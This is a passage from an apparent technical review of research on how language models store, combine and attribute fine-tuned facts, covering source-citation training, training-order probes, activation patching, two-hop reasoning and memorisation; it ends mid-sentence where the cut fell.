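In an apparent exception to the reversal curse, models trained to predict a function's output from its input could also work out the input from the output. Treutlein and colleagues suggest this works because the functions are simple and the model could already invert functions of that kind. Once it has learned that a function adds 14, it can subtract 14 without recalling any training pair. No comparable rule would let it work out Castane's name from the name of a bridge.

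Fine-tuning also worked better than putting the examples in the prompt, whereas Lampinen and colleagues found the opposite with Gemini. But GPT-3.5's prompt held at most 200 examples, while fine-tuning used thousands, and the model could not write out its reasoning about the examples in its prompt. Treutlein and colleagues also chose tasks that would show what fine-tuning could do, and performance was still unreliable. The models struggled with more complicated functions, and did poorly in absolute terms when they had to identify two functions that the training data mixed together without naming either.

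In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that models can make such inferences whether or not the connection makes sense. They fine-tuned five models on facts about invented people. The training text gave both a city and a language for a fifth of the people, and only a city for the rest. The models ranked the correct language for those remaining people at or very near the top. The models also learned arbitrary links, such as one between a person's country and a programming language, sometimes from only four examples of each pairing.

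The researchers measured the average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates, where 0 is best. A model that ranked the five candidates of the right type first, but in random order, would average about 2. For the real link between cities and languages, the five models scored between 0.00 and 0.13. For the four arbitrary links, 17 of the 20 scores were below 2, some only slightly, and the worst was 4.55, about what a random ranking would give.

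Huang and colleagues call the arbitrary inferences hallucinations, although they were reasonable guesses from training data in which the link always held. Still, a model that works this way can correctly answer a question about someone when the answer wasn't in its training data, and it can answer just as confidently when the pattern doesn't apply to that person.

### What separates the successes from the failures

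Whether a model can use a trained fact depends largely on how many training examples support the answer. Thousands of statements support Paris as an answer, and examples about several people link a city to a language. The pair c → T in codebook 17 is arbitrary, so no other pair helps the model infer it. In the category experiments, performance fell when the researchers reduced the associations between similar entities, which fits this account.

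When an answer does depend on one arbitrary fact, the cue in the question has to resemble the cue the model used in training. Varied biographies help because they tie each fact to the person's name, and Wu and colleagues' marker does the same from the start. A question that gives the fact and asks for the name provides a much weaker cue.

A model's ability to recite a fact is a poor guide to whether it can use that fact in a new way. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested this with facts from pre-training. For instance, they gave each continent an arbitrary animal label, then fine-tuned a model to connect Paris with "crab". If the model used its knowledge that Paris and Munich are both in Europe, it should also connect Munich with "crab". For each of 70 such relations, they measured how accurately a simple probe could read the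 original answer (here, the continent) from the model's activations before fine-tuning.

Across the relations, the probe's accuracy correlated with success on the new labels at 0.87 to 0.92 in each of eleven models. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, how common the subjects were in pre-training text, and the numbers of answers and training examples. Mehri and Schütze call facts "active" if they support new learning and "inert" if a model can only recall them. Their evidence is correlational, but Allen-Zhu and Li changed the training text and found that readability and extraction improved together.

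The codebook failure is still puzzling because the omitted pairs run in the same direction in the definition as in the encoding, and the model had plenty of practice at encoding. In Allen-Zhu and Li's mixed training, similar practice was enough for 86.6 per cent accuracy. T was never an output in the encodings for codebook 17, so training on them may have lowered its probability in that setting, much as Gemini learned to prefer the wrong celebrities. The people whom Allen-Zhu and Li held back for testing had no practice questions at all, so the model had not been trained to give other answers about them. An experimenter could test this explanation by leaving some codebooks out of the encoding exercises altogether.

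If hundreds of reports about the Orrin Valley carry the *Bulletin*'s name, a model may learn to associate the valley with the newspaper. It could then name the *Bulletin* as the source of the Castane report without any memory of where the report appeared. The association would not help it name the issue number. A fair test of source memory therefore has to ask for the issue, or use documents whose subjects give no clue to their sources.

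## Experiments on recalling the source and time of learning

Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2023), in *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?*, pointed out that developers normally train models on text separated from its origin, and proposed models that could cite their training data. Later researchers added source names to training text and measured how well models learned them. Researchers who study the time of learning instead look for traces of the order of training.

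### Document identifiers

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) generated 100,000 short documents from invented biographies like those Allen-Zhu and Li used. Each document mixed facts about two to four people, such as "Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams", and each fact appeared in only one document. Each document's identifier joined the first three letters of the people's surnames in random order, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh" for Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston. Many people shared a surname, and facts about one person were usually spread over several documents, so the surname in a question wasn't enough to identify the right document.

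The researchers trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on four versions of these documents:

- with no identifier
- with the identifier once, at the start
- with the identifier once, at the end
- with the identifier after every sentence

In a second stage, the researchers trained the model to answer questions about half of the documents and give the document's identifier after each answer. They then asked 20,000 questions about the other half, whose identifiers had appeared only in the first stage. A program restricted the model's citations to existing identifiers, and the researchers scored a citation only when the answer before it was correct.

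The model rarely cited the right document when the identifier appeared only once, at the start or the end. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model's first choice was right 47.3 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 39.8 per cent when random eight-digit numbers replaced the surnames. A random number is unrelated to a document's contents, and a guess among 100,000 documents would almost never be right, so the weights must have linked many individual facts to their sources.

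The loss argument predicts the failure with identifiers at the start, since that order trains the model to predict the text from the identifier. It also suggested that identifiers at the end should work better, and on their own they did not. Training with the identifier at the end raises

p(identifier | the whole document)

but a question supplies only one fact from the document. The same mismatch stopped Allen-Zhu and Li's models from naming a person's employer when they had only the person's name.

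Khalifa and colleagues then kept the identifier at the end and changed only the second stage. They trained the model to answer the question, recite the rest of the document, and then give the identifier. The model could then cite documents from the other half reasonably well. The second stage had not included those documents, so the model must have learned their identifiers in the first stage, even though it could not produce them straight after an answer. This is good evidence that a source can be stored in the weights even when an ordinary question does not retrieve it. It also comes closer to episodic recall than most of the experiments so far, because the model recovers part of the original passage and uses it to find the source. But these documents were only a few sentences long, and the model had trained on them for ten passes.

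### Why shuffled copies mattered

The successful models had trained on three copies of every document, each with its sentences in a different order. Without the shuffled copies, citation was poor even when the identifier followed every sentence. Copying facts into other documents improved the model's answers but not its citations.

Copying within a document probably explains much of this. If a document's sentences always appear in the same order, the model needs to recall the identifier only from the first sentence, because it can copy every later identifier from earlier in the text. Shuffling puts other sentences first and so links more of the facts to the identifier, whereas placing a fact in several documents links it to several competing identifiers. If this explanation is right, longer documents should be harder to cite, because a smaller share of their sentences ever comes first. They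 were, although Khalifa and colleagues attribute this to the limited information that a short identifier can represent.

Training can also link a document to the wrong identifier. Developers often pack several documents into one training sequence, which lets the model attend to one document while predicting the identifier of the next. In early trials this severely impaired citation, so Khalifa and colleagues blocked attention between documents. Repeating the identifiers also lengthened the training text by about 80 per cent and made the model worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text.

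### Citing real documents

*Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models on more realistic text. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and invented documents that the models could not have seen before. Each document's title served as its identifier.

They also generated training questions, totalling about seven times as much text as the documents. Some questions named a title and asked about the document's contents, which trained the link from source to fact. Others required an answer that drew on several documents and gave the right title after each statement, which trained the link from fact to source. They then trained all the models to answer questions with citations. The table shows the percentage of the 7-billion-parameter model's citations that were correct.

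| Training before the citation practice | Invented documents | Scientific papers | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.6 | 20.0 |
| Title at the end of each chunk | 2.4 | 2.4 | 24.1 |
| Title after each fact | 2.5 | 2.5 | 20.5 |
| Generated questions, source to fact | 12.6 | 23.6 | 26.7 |
| Generated questions, fact to source | 21.6 | 30.8 | 31.4 |
| Both kinds of generated question | 24.4 | 32.6 | 30.9 |

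Repeating the title after each fact had almost no effect here, although a similar method worked on Khalifa and colleagues' uniform sentences. Real questions tend to reword a fact or combine several, so they seldom match the words that came before the title in training. The Wikipedia scores are a poor measure of source memory, because an article's title is often the name of the thing in the question.

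In a separate experiment on the invented documents, Huang and colleagues cued the model with a whole document, part of one, or a question with its correct answer. They measured how often the model's first choice of title was right.

| Cue | Title at the end | Title at the end, more passes | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 27.0% | 74.6% | 95.2% |
| Part of the document | 5.8% | 10.6% | 72.8% |
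| Question and correct answer | 8.6% | 6.6% | 66.4% |

Extra passes through the same text made the model much better at naming a document when shown its full text, but no better at naming the source of a single fact. Someone who tested only with questions about single facts would conclude that the extra training had taught the model nothing about sources.

The models trained on generated questions did not cite the right documents just by picking titles that sounded right. When the researchers ranked all 6,822 titles by similarity to each question and answer, the correct title came 208th on average. For the questions where the titles helped least, it came 761st on average, but the model still cited the right document 40 per cent of the time.

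Weights can therefore hold thousands of links between facts and sources. However, the generated questions taught these links directly, perhaps including some that the test asked about. The results show that developers can train a model to remember sources, but not that a model learns a source just from training on a document that contains its title. Rewording the facts without adding questions about sources helped less. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model without this training, scored 93 out of 100 for its answers about the scientific papers and 0 for its citations. That comparison is a little unfair, because GPT-4.1 had to write titles freely, while a program restricted the Qwen models to real ones. The test also could not reveal anything like source amnesia in the Qwen models, because they always had to name an existing document.

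### Learned trust in a source

A source can also influence what a model learns without the model being able to recall that source. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people meaningless aliases and fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions of the aliases and on questions and answers about them. Each definition consisted of a random tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra".

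The tags acted as sources. Definitions with one tag, the reliable one, always agreed with the questions and answers, and definitions with the other always disagreed. If a reliable definition said that the alias xyz was Cleopatra, the answers about xyz were true of Cleopatra. A second round of training used new definitions, some with each tag, and no questions. The model then answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, and it first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters.

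The researchers tested whether the model had kept a record of the tags by training a probe to identify an alias's tag from the model's activations during a question about that alias. The probe did no better than chance when definitions began with the tag, but it succeeded when the tag came after the alias. This fits the loss argument, since only the second order trains the model to predict the tag from the alias. Yet the reliable tag had its effect in both orders, so a model can learn more from a reliable source without keeping a record that a probe can read of which facts came from it.

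The tag may have its effect during training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared the gradient from each definition with the gradients from questions about the same alias. After the first round, these gradients pointed in more similar directions for definitions with the reliable tag than for those with the unreliable one. An update on a reliable definition would therefore also improve the answers to related questions, without the model having to look up the tag later.

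The claim that models learn to trust reliable sources needs qualification. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, definitions with a new tag worked better than those with the reliable tag, which the researchers could not explain. The tags were also artificial strings that were consistently paired with either true or false definitions, so warnings in ordinary prose may work differently.

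### A signal of training order

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, found a clear trace of training order. They used questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, again replacing each name with an alias, either a random string or a phrase such as "prickly cyan mouse". They divided the people at random into six groups and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on one group after another, with five passes through each.

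They then asked the model about each alias using a question format that was not in the training data, such as "What does prickly cyan mouse mean?", and recorded its activations just before the answer. They averaged the activations for each group and projected the six averages onto a suitable plane, where they lay roughly on a straight line in the order of training. The line pointed in much the same direction in four separate runs with different aliases.

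The signal was also strong enough to classify individual people. A probe trained on 80 per cent of the people in the first and last groups classified the rest correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Neighbouring groups were harder to tell apart, especially the oldest ones.

A probe is separate from the model, so the researchers also tested whether the model itself could use the signal. They fine-tuned a model on two groups in turn, then trained it to identify which stage some of the aliases came from. It was right 79.8 per cent of the time on aliases left out of this second training. The weights therefore held usable information about training order, although it is unclear whether a model could report it without such training.

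Several checks support the result. Probe accuracy fell to 50 per cent when the researchers shuffled the labels, used a model that had not been fine-tuned, or mixed all six groups from the start. The signal also appeared in Qwen2.5 models, after a single pass through more varied text, and after LoRA training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where the probe was about 85 per cent accurate.

The probe may instead detect how well the model predicts recent material. *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* reports that activations in the later layers of Llama 3.2 1B show how well the model predicted the token it has just read, and suggests that a lower loss on recent data might account for the training-order signal. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested related explanations. They matched the probe's early and late examples on six statistics of the activations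 and, in a separate test, on seven statistics of the model's output, including its confidence. At most token positions, this matching reduced the probe's accuracy no more than using the same number of random examples. Controlling for confidence over longer continuations lowered accuracy by several percentage points. A simple difference in confidence is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the tests matched one set of statistics at a time, so several small differences together might explain more.

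### A graded trace or a record of an occasion

A model can guess the training stage accurately without remembering the training encounter. It might carry only a signal of how strongly or recently it trained on something, and the researchers ran further experiments to find out what that signal measures.

Training on one of the six groups again at the end moved that group's average to the most recent position, so the signal does not mark the first encounter. Training on one group for 15 passes instead of five also shifted its average towards the recent end. The signal therefore depends on the amount of training as well as its timing.

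They then trained the model for 30 more passes on all six groups mixed together. Every group had now appeared equally recently, so a signal that reflected only the latest exposure should have disappeared. The probe's accuracy fell from over 90 to about 63 per cent, but the six averages kept their original order. With the more natural aliases, accuracy fell from about 80 to about 60 per cent. The signal seems to place each person on a scale according to how recently and how much the model trained on that person, with some influence from older training. A record of occasions would also have to show, for instance, that the model trained on the same person in two separate stages.

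Another experiment tested more directly for such a record. Every person appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. For example, a model might have learned when someone was born in the first stage and what they did in the second. The probe could no longer rely on how recently the model had trained on the person, so it had to identify which stage contained a particular question. It was right only about 60 per cent of the time, and the signal disappeared after mixed training.

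The comparison with the 90 per cent result is a little uneven, since that figure comes from the first and last of six stages. But the model that itself reported training stages had also trained in two stages, and it was right about 80 per cent of the time. The experiments suggest that these small models keep a fairly durable trace of when they last trained on text about a person, but only a weak, short-lived trace of when they trained on a particular statement.

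If Mirela Castane appeared only in the first round of training, a model might learn to date the Castane report from its trace of her name. If other reports about her appeared in the second round, that trace would no longer identify the round that contained the bridge closure. To say when it learned of the closure, the model needs a link between the statement and the occasion on which it was trained on it, and training preserves that link least well.

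### Traces of order from pre-training

Fine-tuning in separate blocks makes the order of training unusually easy to detect. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, looked for traces of this order after ordinary pre-training, where developers shuffle the texts. They wanted a way to prove that one model derives from another. They compared the probability the finished model gave each of up to a million training sequences with that sequence's place in the training order. Later sequences tended to be slightly more probable.

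The correlations were between 0.001 and 0.1. Even at 0.1, training order accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in how the sequences rank. The pattern is unmistakable across so many sequences, but it would be almost useless for dating any one of them. A weak trace of this kind is consistent with the loss argument.

Potts (2026), in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, gives an example of how the trace arises. When researchers inserted a passage once into the training of OLMo 2 7B, the model's loss on it fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 training steps, then rose and settled between 2.50 and 2.55, with much of the reduction remaining after 200 steps. The reduction has had longer to fade for passages seen early in training, but passages also vary in predictability, which easily hides this effect.

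Models carry much clearer information about when their training data ended. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimates a model's "current year" from the verb tenses it associates with different years. Across 13 models, the estimate differed from the actual end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years. A model can learn this from how past and future years are described across many documents, without storing when it learned any particular fact. The result is therefore closer to semantic memory than to memory for a training encounter.

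### Telling what a model read from what it wrote

Reality monitoring is the ability to tell whether one saw something or only imagined it. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a human test of this ability for six Gemma and Llama models. On some trials the model received a pair of words and had to repeat the second, while on others it received one word and had to supply the second itself. It then had to identify where the second word came from.

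When asked immediately, the models recognised their own words every time. In a harder version, they completed 10 or 20 pairs before the source questions began. Without feedback, they correctly identified the source of 76 per cent of the words they had received but only 38 per cent of those they had supplied. Most models tended to say they had received every word, and most scored close to zero on d′, which measures discrimination separately from such bias. Llama 3.3 70B was a clear exception, scoring 2.01 after 10 pairs and 1.62 after 20.

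These results concern in-context memory, because the words came from earlier in the same conversation. They don't show whether a model can tell which of its training documents supplied a fact. The experiments also used the software's default limit on conversation length. If that limit cut off the earliest turns, some models were judging words they could no longer see.

*Context or Knowledge* (2026) studies whether models can distinguish a document in the prompt from knowledge in the weights. It considers two ways a model could report an answer's source without any record of how it produced the answer. The model could reread the document or check whether the answer fits the knowledge in its weights. The researchers also found a signal related to the source in the values the model cached for the question and answer. Changing these values could alter the model's report, and it also changed which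 source supplied the answer. This signal is in the cache and not in the weights, like the position signal that lets models order passages.

A cited passage can also support an answer that did not come from it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced facts in retrieved passages with false ones and asked the models the same questions again, to test whether the answers followed the passages. Across the models tested, between 1.2 and 15.7 per cent of the claims that could carry a citation came from the weights instead. When a model answered from its weights, it cited a passage that agreed with its answer, so the usual check of whether the passage supports the claim could not detect the problem.

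The same difficulty arises when a model cites training documents from its weights. In Khalifa and colleagues' data, each fact appeared in only one document, so the document that supported an answer was also the one the model had learned the fact from. Many real facts appear in several documents, so a model could cite one that supports its answer without remembering where it learned the fact.

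## Measurements of where trained facts sit inside the network

Besides varying the questions and the training text, researchers can change a network's internal values while it answers. If moving only values the model computed itself turns a wrong answer into a right one, the model probably already had the information.

### Layers, the residual stream and patching

For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer updates in two steps:

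a = h + attention(h, earlier tokens)

h′ = a + feed-forward(a)

Here h is the token's state as it enters the layer, and h′ is its state as it leaves. The equations omit some rescaling. The feed-forward network, unlike attention, processes each token separately.

Every layer has its own weights, and a state passes through the layers once, from first to last. This can make a multi-hop question hard to answer, such as which river flows under the bridge that Castane closed. If the model identifies the bridge only in layer 20, and the weights that link the bridge to its river are in layer 10, the state has already passed the layer where those weights could be used.

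Activation patching tests what a state contains. A researcher saves the state of certain tokens at one layer during one run of the model, overwrites a state in a second run with the saved one, and checks whether the answer changes. Causal tracing, which some editing methods use to choose which weights to change, is a version of this technique. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that if patching restores the right answer, the patched state was sufficient to produce it. To show that the state was necessary, a researcher has to put a state from a failed run into a successful one.

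Patching also erases what earlier layers wrote into the state, so it can't easily distinguish the component that retrieves a fact from those that pass it along. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) swapped weights instead. They fine-tuned four models on invented facts about films and their actors, then ran the original models with the fine-tuned weights switched on only at chosen tokens. Using the fine-tuned weights at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer nearly restored the fine-tuned performance, while using them everywhere else restored almost nothing. For some models and sentences, one of these two positions was enough, so a fine-tuned fact need not have a single location.

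### Knowing a fact and using it

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, studied facts that models could recall but not combine. They took facts from one biomedical and one academic database and trained models on questions about one fact at a time. Before training, the models could answer at most 6 per cent of a sample of these questions. For example, a model learned that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo, and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The researchers then asked it which drug targets the proteins expressed in the embryo.

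In one set of runs, Dai and colleagues trained each fresh copy of a model on only the facts needed for one two-step question. With LoRA, four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters learned the facts after about 10 or 11 passes on average, but after 30 passes they answered only 30 to 33 per cent of the questions. The successful runs answered reliably from about pass 15 to 17. Full fine-tuning raised the final score to about 60 per cent for the two Qwen models but left the two Llama models at about 30 per cent, so LoRA's limits explain only part of the gap between learning the facts and answering the questions.

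In the other runs, they trained each model on 1,000 facts at once. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on the biomedical facts:

| Test | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Single facts from training | 99.6% |
| Two-step questions | 12.4% |
| Two-step questions, with written reasoning | 39.0% |
| Two-step questions, after patching in a state from an unrelated question | 19.4% |
| Two-step questions, after moving the model's own state between layers | 50.4% |

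The same model scored 77.4 per cent on questions about what two entities have in common, such as a protein that carries two different drugs. These questions are easier because the answer is also the trained answer to the single-fact question about each entity.

### Moving a state between layers

The last row of the table comes from a procedure that Dai and colleagues call self-patching. For the embryo question, it works like this:

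1. Run the model on the two-step question and save the state of the word "embryo" at one layer, say layer 20.
2. Run the same question again, but overwrite the state of "embryo" at another layer, say layer 10, with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run and check the answer.
4. Repeat for every pair of layers.

The results form a square grid, with the source layer on one axis and the target layer on the other. On the diagonal, each state is put back where it came from, so those cells show what the model does without intervention.

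Dai and colleagues drew these maps throughout training. Moving states rarely helped before the model had memorised the facts. Around the time it memorised them, a region of successful cells appeared away from the diagonal and then grew. In some runs the region reached the diagonal and the model began to answer unaided, while in others the region stopped short. Among the runs that eventually succeeded, moving a state at the point of memorisation could fully restore the answer in 63 per cent of 43 Qwen runs and 73 per cent of 26 Llama runs. The unaided models answered correctly at that point in only 5 per cent of the Qwen runs and 12 per cent of the Llama runs.

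The most useful moves took a state from an early or late layer and put it into a middle one. Moving a late state back makes sense because the state of "embryo" may carry IGFBP3 by then, and the model gets a second pass through the layers that could find the drug. The benefit of moving an early state forward is harder to explain, since the state skips several layers. Dai and colleagues propose that training stores facts in early and late layers, and that the middle layers combine them.

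The 50.4 per cent is an upper bound. A question counted as recovered if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and choosing that pair requires knowing the answer. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model has 36 layers, which allows 1,260 moves per question, and some could succeed by luck. The patches from unrelated questions don't fully control for this, because Dai and colleagues replaced each state only at its own layer, which gave 36 attempts.

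Another of their tests makes luck a less likely explanation. In about 500 runs where Qwen2.5-7B had memorised the facts but never answered the two-step question, patching the starting entity recovered 64 per cent of the answers, compared with 14 per cent for a random position in the prompt. Luck should have produced similar rates if both got the same number of attempts. States copied from the trained single-fact question also worked at much the same pairs of layers (a correlation of 0.80), which suggests that the useful information came from the learned fact.

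Errors in Mehri and Schütze's experiment also suggest that the answer depends on the model's internal state for the entity. When a fine-tuned model gave Munich the wrong animal, they worked out which continent that animal stood for. That continent was more often among the top answers of a probe applied to the city's internal state than among the original model's top answers.

A patch can still make a network do something it doesn't normally do. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that patching part of an activation can switch on an otherwise dormant pathway. In one example from that paper, cited in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching one direction in a layer's activations reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 46.7 per cent, while patching the whole activation changed it by only 8 per cent. Dai and colleagues avoided this problem by copying whole states.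 But a middle layer doesn't normally receive a late layer's state, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) suggests that unusual activations may make conclusions unreliable. The patching results are therefore better evidence that the network could use the facts than that it normally keeps them in particular layers.

Written reasoning gives a more practical estimate because it doesn't require knowing the answer in advance. In Dai and colleagues' tests, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 12.4 to 39.0 per cent, even though they marked any response without the required answer label as wrong. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly.

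### Why learning stalls

Dai and colleagues trained only on single-fact questions. For a one-token answer with probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to the answer's score is p − 1. Its size falls from 0.5 when p is 0.5 to 0.001 when p is 0.999. Once the model recalls a fact reliably, the loss therefore does almost nothing to change it further, even if the fact isn't yet in the layers used to answer a two-step question.

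This explanation fits the maps that stop short of the diagonal, but it is incomplete. Dai and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that scales each update by the size of recent gradients, so small gradients don't always produce small updates. More fundamentally, the loss doesn't measure two-step answers, so any spread of the fact into the middle layers is a side effect of learning to answer the direct question.

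Their remedy adds a term that rewards this spread:

loss = −log p(answer) + λ × average of ‖h_mid − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

The average is over the tokens of the entity in the question. In the 36-layer Qwen model, h_mid is the state at layer 18 and h_late is the state at layer 27. Training treats h_late as a fixed target and adjusts the weights up to the middle layer so that h_mid matches it. λ sets how much this matching counts in training. The method uses no two-step questions, and the finished model needs no patching.

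With λ = 1, two-step accuracy rose from 9.6 to 18.7 per cent in that model and from 8.5 to 16.6 per cent in the smaller Qwen model. Two Llama models gained only about 2 percentage points each. Two-step accuracy improved in all 12 paired runs, but most two-step answers were still wrong. Direct recall stayed near its previous level.

Applying the extra term to the tokens just before the entity had no effect, so the entity's state seems to matter. The direction of the match mattered less than the theory might suggest. In pilot runs, pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 worked about as well as pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 (15.9 and 15.3 per cent). The remedy may therefore work partly by making the entity's state more similar across layers, not only by bringing information from later layers into earlier ones.

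### Extractive structures and the order of training

Storing a fact in the right place helps only if other parts of the network can find and use it. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) describes three kinds of component that have to work together. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and someone asks which language people speak in his city. Informative components store the new link from Doe to Tokyo. Upstream components turn the question into a state that activates this link. Downstream components take "Tokyo" and produce "Japanese", using knowledge from pre-training.

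Feng and colleagues identified these components in OLMo-7B by combining original and fine-tuned weights. For example, a component is informative if putting its fine-tuned weights into the original model makes the right answer more likely.

They then held some layers fixed during fine-tuning. In one data set the new fact was the first step, as with Doe and Tokyo. In the other it was the second, for example when a model learns who the mayor of London is and must then name the mayor of the city with Tower Bridge. The table gives the average rank of the right answer among the candidates, where 0 is best and an untrained model scores above 9.

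| Layers held fixed | New fact as first step | New fact as second step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |

The models recalled the new facts perfectly in all three conditions, so a test of direct recall would have shown no difference between the conditions. However, where a model stored a fact largely determined how it could use that fact.

Feng and colleagues also asked how a network acquires its extractive structures. Suppose a model has already stored the fact that Doe lives in Tokyo when it is trained on a sentence about Doe speaking Japanese. It can lower its loss by memorising the sentence, or by strengthening a route from the stored fact to the answer, which it can later reuse for other people. If the sentence comes before the fact, the model can't strengthen such a route because it hasn't stored the fact yet.

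To test this, Feng and colleagues paired cities with arbitrary animals and trained the model on 80 people, each with a city and the matching animal. They presented the cities first, the animals first, or the two mixed, and the model learned all the statements each time. They then taught it the cities of 20 new people and tested whether it could infer the animals. It did much worse if the animals had come first in the first training. Even then it improved slightly, which they can't explain.

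They also isolated the weight changes from the second stage, when the model learned the animals after the cities, and added them to a copy that had learned different cities for the same people. This improved the average rank of the animals implied by the new cities from 9.13 to 1.13. Adding the changes from training on the animals alone improved it only to 8.38. In the second stage, the model had evidently learned a reusable step from city to animal, along with some memorised answers.

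The order effect is compatible with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that practice questions barely helped once a model had memorised its biographies. Learning the facts first helps only if the model stores them in a form that later training can build on. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had tied each fact to several preceding facts, while Feng and colleagues' statements tied the city directly to the name. The effects were sensitive to the learning rate, and weaker in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models than in OLMo.

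### Limits of the wrong-layer explanation

Before Dai and colleagues' work, *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a model can find a fact too late to use it. The study used two-step questions about facts from pre-training, such as who is married to the performer of "Imagine", and selected those that models got wrong despite having learned both facts. Copying a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one could correct 32 to 66 per cent of these, again with the best layers chosen after seeing the results. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) instead proposes that such copying makes the model more likely to recall the entities needed for later steps, which does not require a strict order of layers.

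Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested the layer explanation more directly in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They trained models on fictional people, with separate documents stating who each person's spouse was and where that spouse was born. The models knew each fact and could combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but they performed at chance when they had to name the spouse's birthplace immediately. If facts were stored in random layers, about half the pairs should have been in a usable order, so layer order alone couldn't explain a complete failure.

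Balesni and colleagues then trained the first fact of each pair into the early layers of Llama 3 8B and the second into later ones. Accuracy remained near chance. They suggest that the state a model builds to output a spouse's name may not work as an input for looking up the spouse's birthplace. Writing the name down solves this because the name becomes an ordinary input token again.

The same model reached about 20 per cent when one fact was new and the other came from pre-training. It also had some success when both new facts shared a training document, because the first person's name then comes before the birthplace and training can link the two directly. These results fit Feng and colleagues' account better than an explanation based on layers alone, because pre-training gives a model many chances to build routes from familiar entities to their attributes.

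### From facts to occasions

The models in these experiments correctly answered direct questions about the separate facts, so the facts were stored. The patching results show that existing parts of the network can sometimes combine those facts when those parts receive the right state. This strengthens the "stored and out of reach" explanation for reasoning failures, but none of the experiments tested memory for order, source or time of learning.

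Patching could be more informative for those questions, because the model often gives no correct direct answer to show that anything was stored. A researcher could take reports whose issue number a model can't name and move the state of a name such as "Castane" between layers. If the model then produced "issue 12" more often than it did with states from other reports, given the same number of attempts, its weights would very probably contain the link. A failed search would be weaker evidence, since the link might depend on several words of the report together. Moving a state also can't supply a link that training never formed, and reversed facts may lack one if models store each direction separately.

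Order would be harder to test this way, because the model would need usable positions for two passages and a way to compare them. The probes that detected training order tested for a trace attached to one person at a time.

Feng and colleagues' account also suggests why a model might fail to recall a source it has stored. Training on ordinary text gives a model plenty of practice in going from a city to its language, but probably little in going from a learned fact to the document that contained it. Khalifa and colleagues added recitation training after their models had learned the documents, and this may have worked because it taught the models a general way to retrieve identifiers already stored in their weights.

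## Studies of word-for-word memorisation and of tracing outputs to training text

Khalifa and colleagues' models could name a document after reciting it, and larger models can recite far longer texts, in a few cases most of a novel. A model that can recite a text word for word must store its order in some form, so training does not always lose that order. The model does this with a chain of links, each from a stretch of text to the token that follows. But it can have such a chain and still be unable to say where a passage comes in the text, which book the passage belongs to, or when the model learned it.

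### What counts as memorised

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that many later studies use. A string s is extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains a k-token string p followed directly by s, and the model, when prompted with p, reproduces s exactly under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. For example, if the training data contained "Mirela Castane closed the Orrin Bridge on 4 May" and the model completed "Mirela Castane closed the" with "Orrin Bridge on 4 May", those last words would be extractable.

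Carlini and colleagues tested whether the GPT-Neo models could complete strings from their own training data word for word. The share completed rose steadily with the logarithm of the model's size, of the number of copies in the training data, and of the prompt's length. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share by 19 percentage points. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33 per cent of the test strings from 50-token prompts and 65 per cent from 450-token prompts. The sample deliberately over-represented repeated strings, so these figures show trends but don't measure how much of an ordinary text a model memorises. Few of the strings were easy to guess without memorisation, since GPT-2, which had trained on different text, completed only about 6 per cent of them. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 per cent.

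A test using only short prompts would therefore have missed about half of the text that longer prompts retrieved. A string that appears only a few times in training, like the Castane report, can rarely be extracted.

### Why one token can end a recitation

The probability that a model reproduces a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

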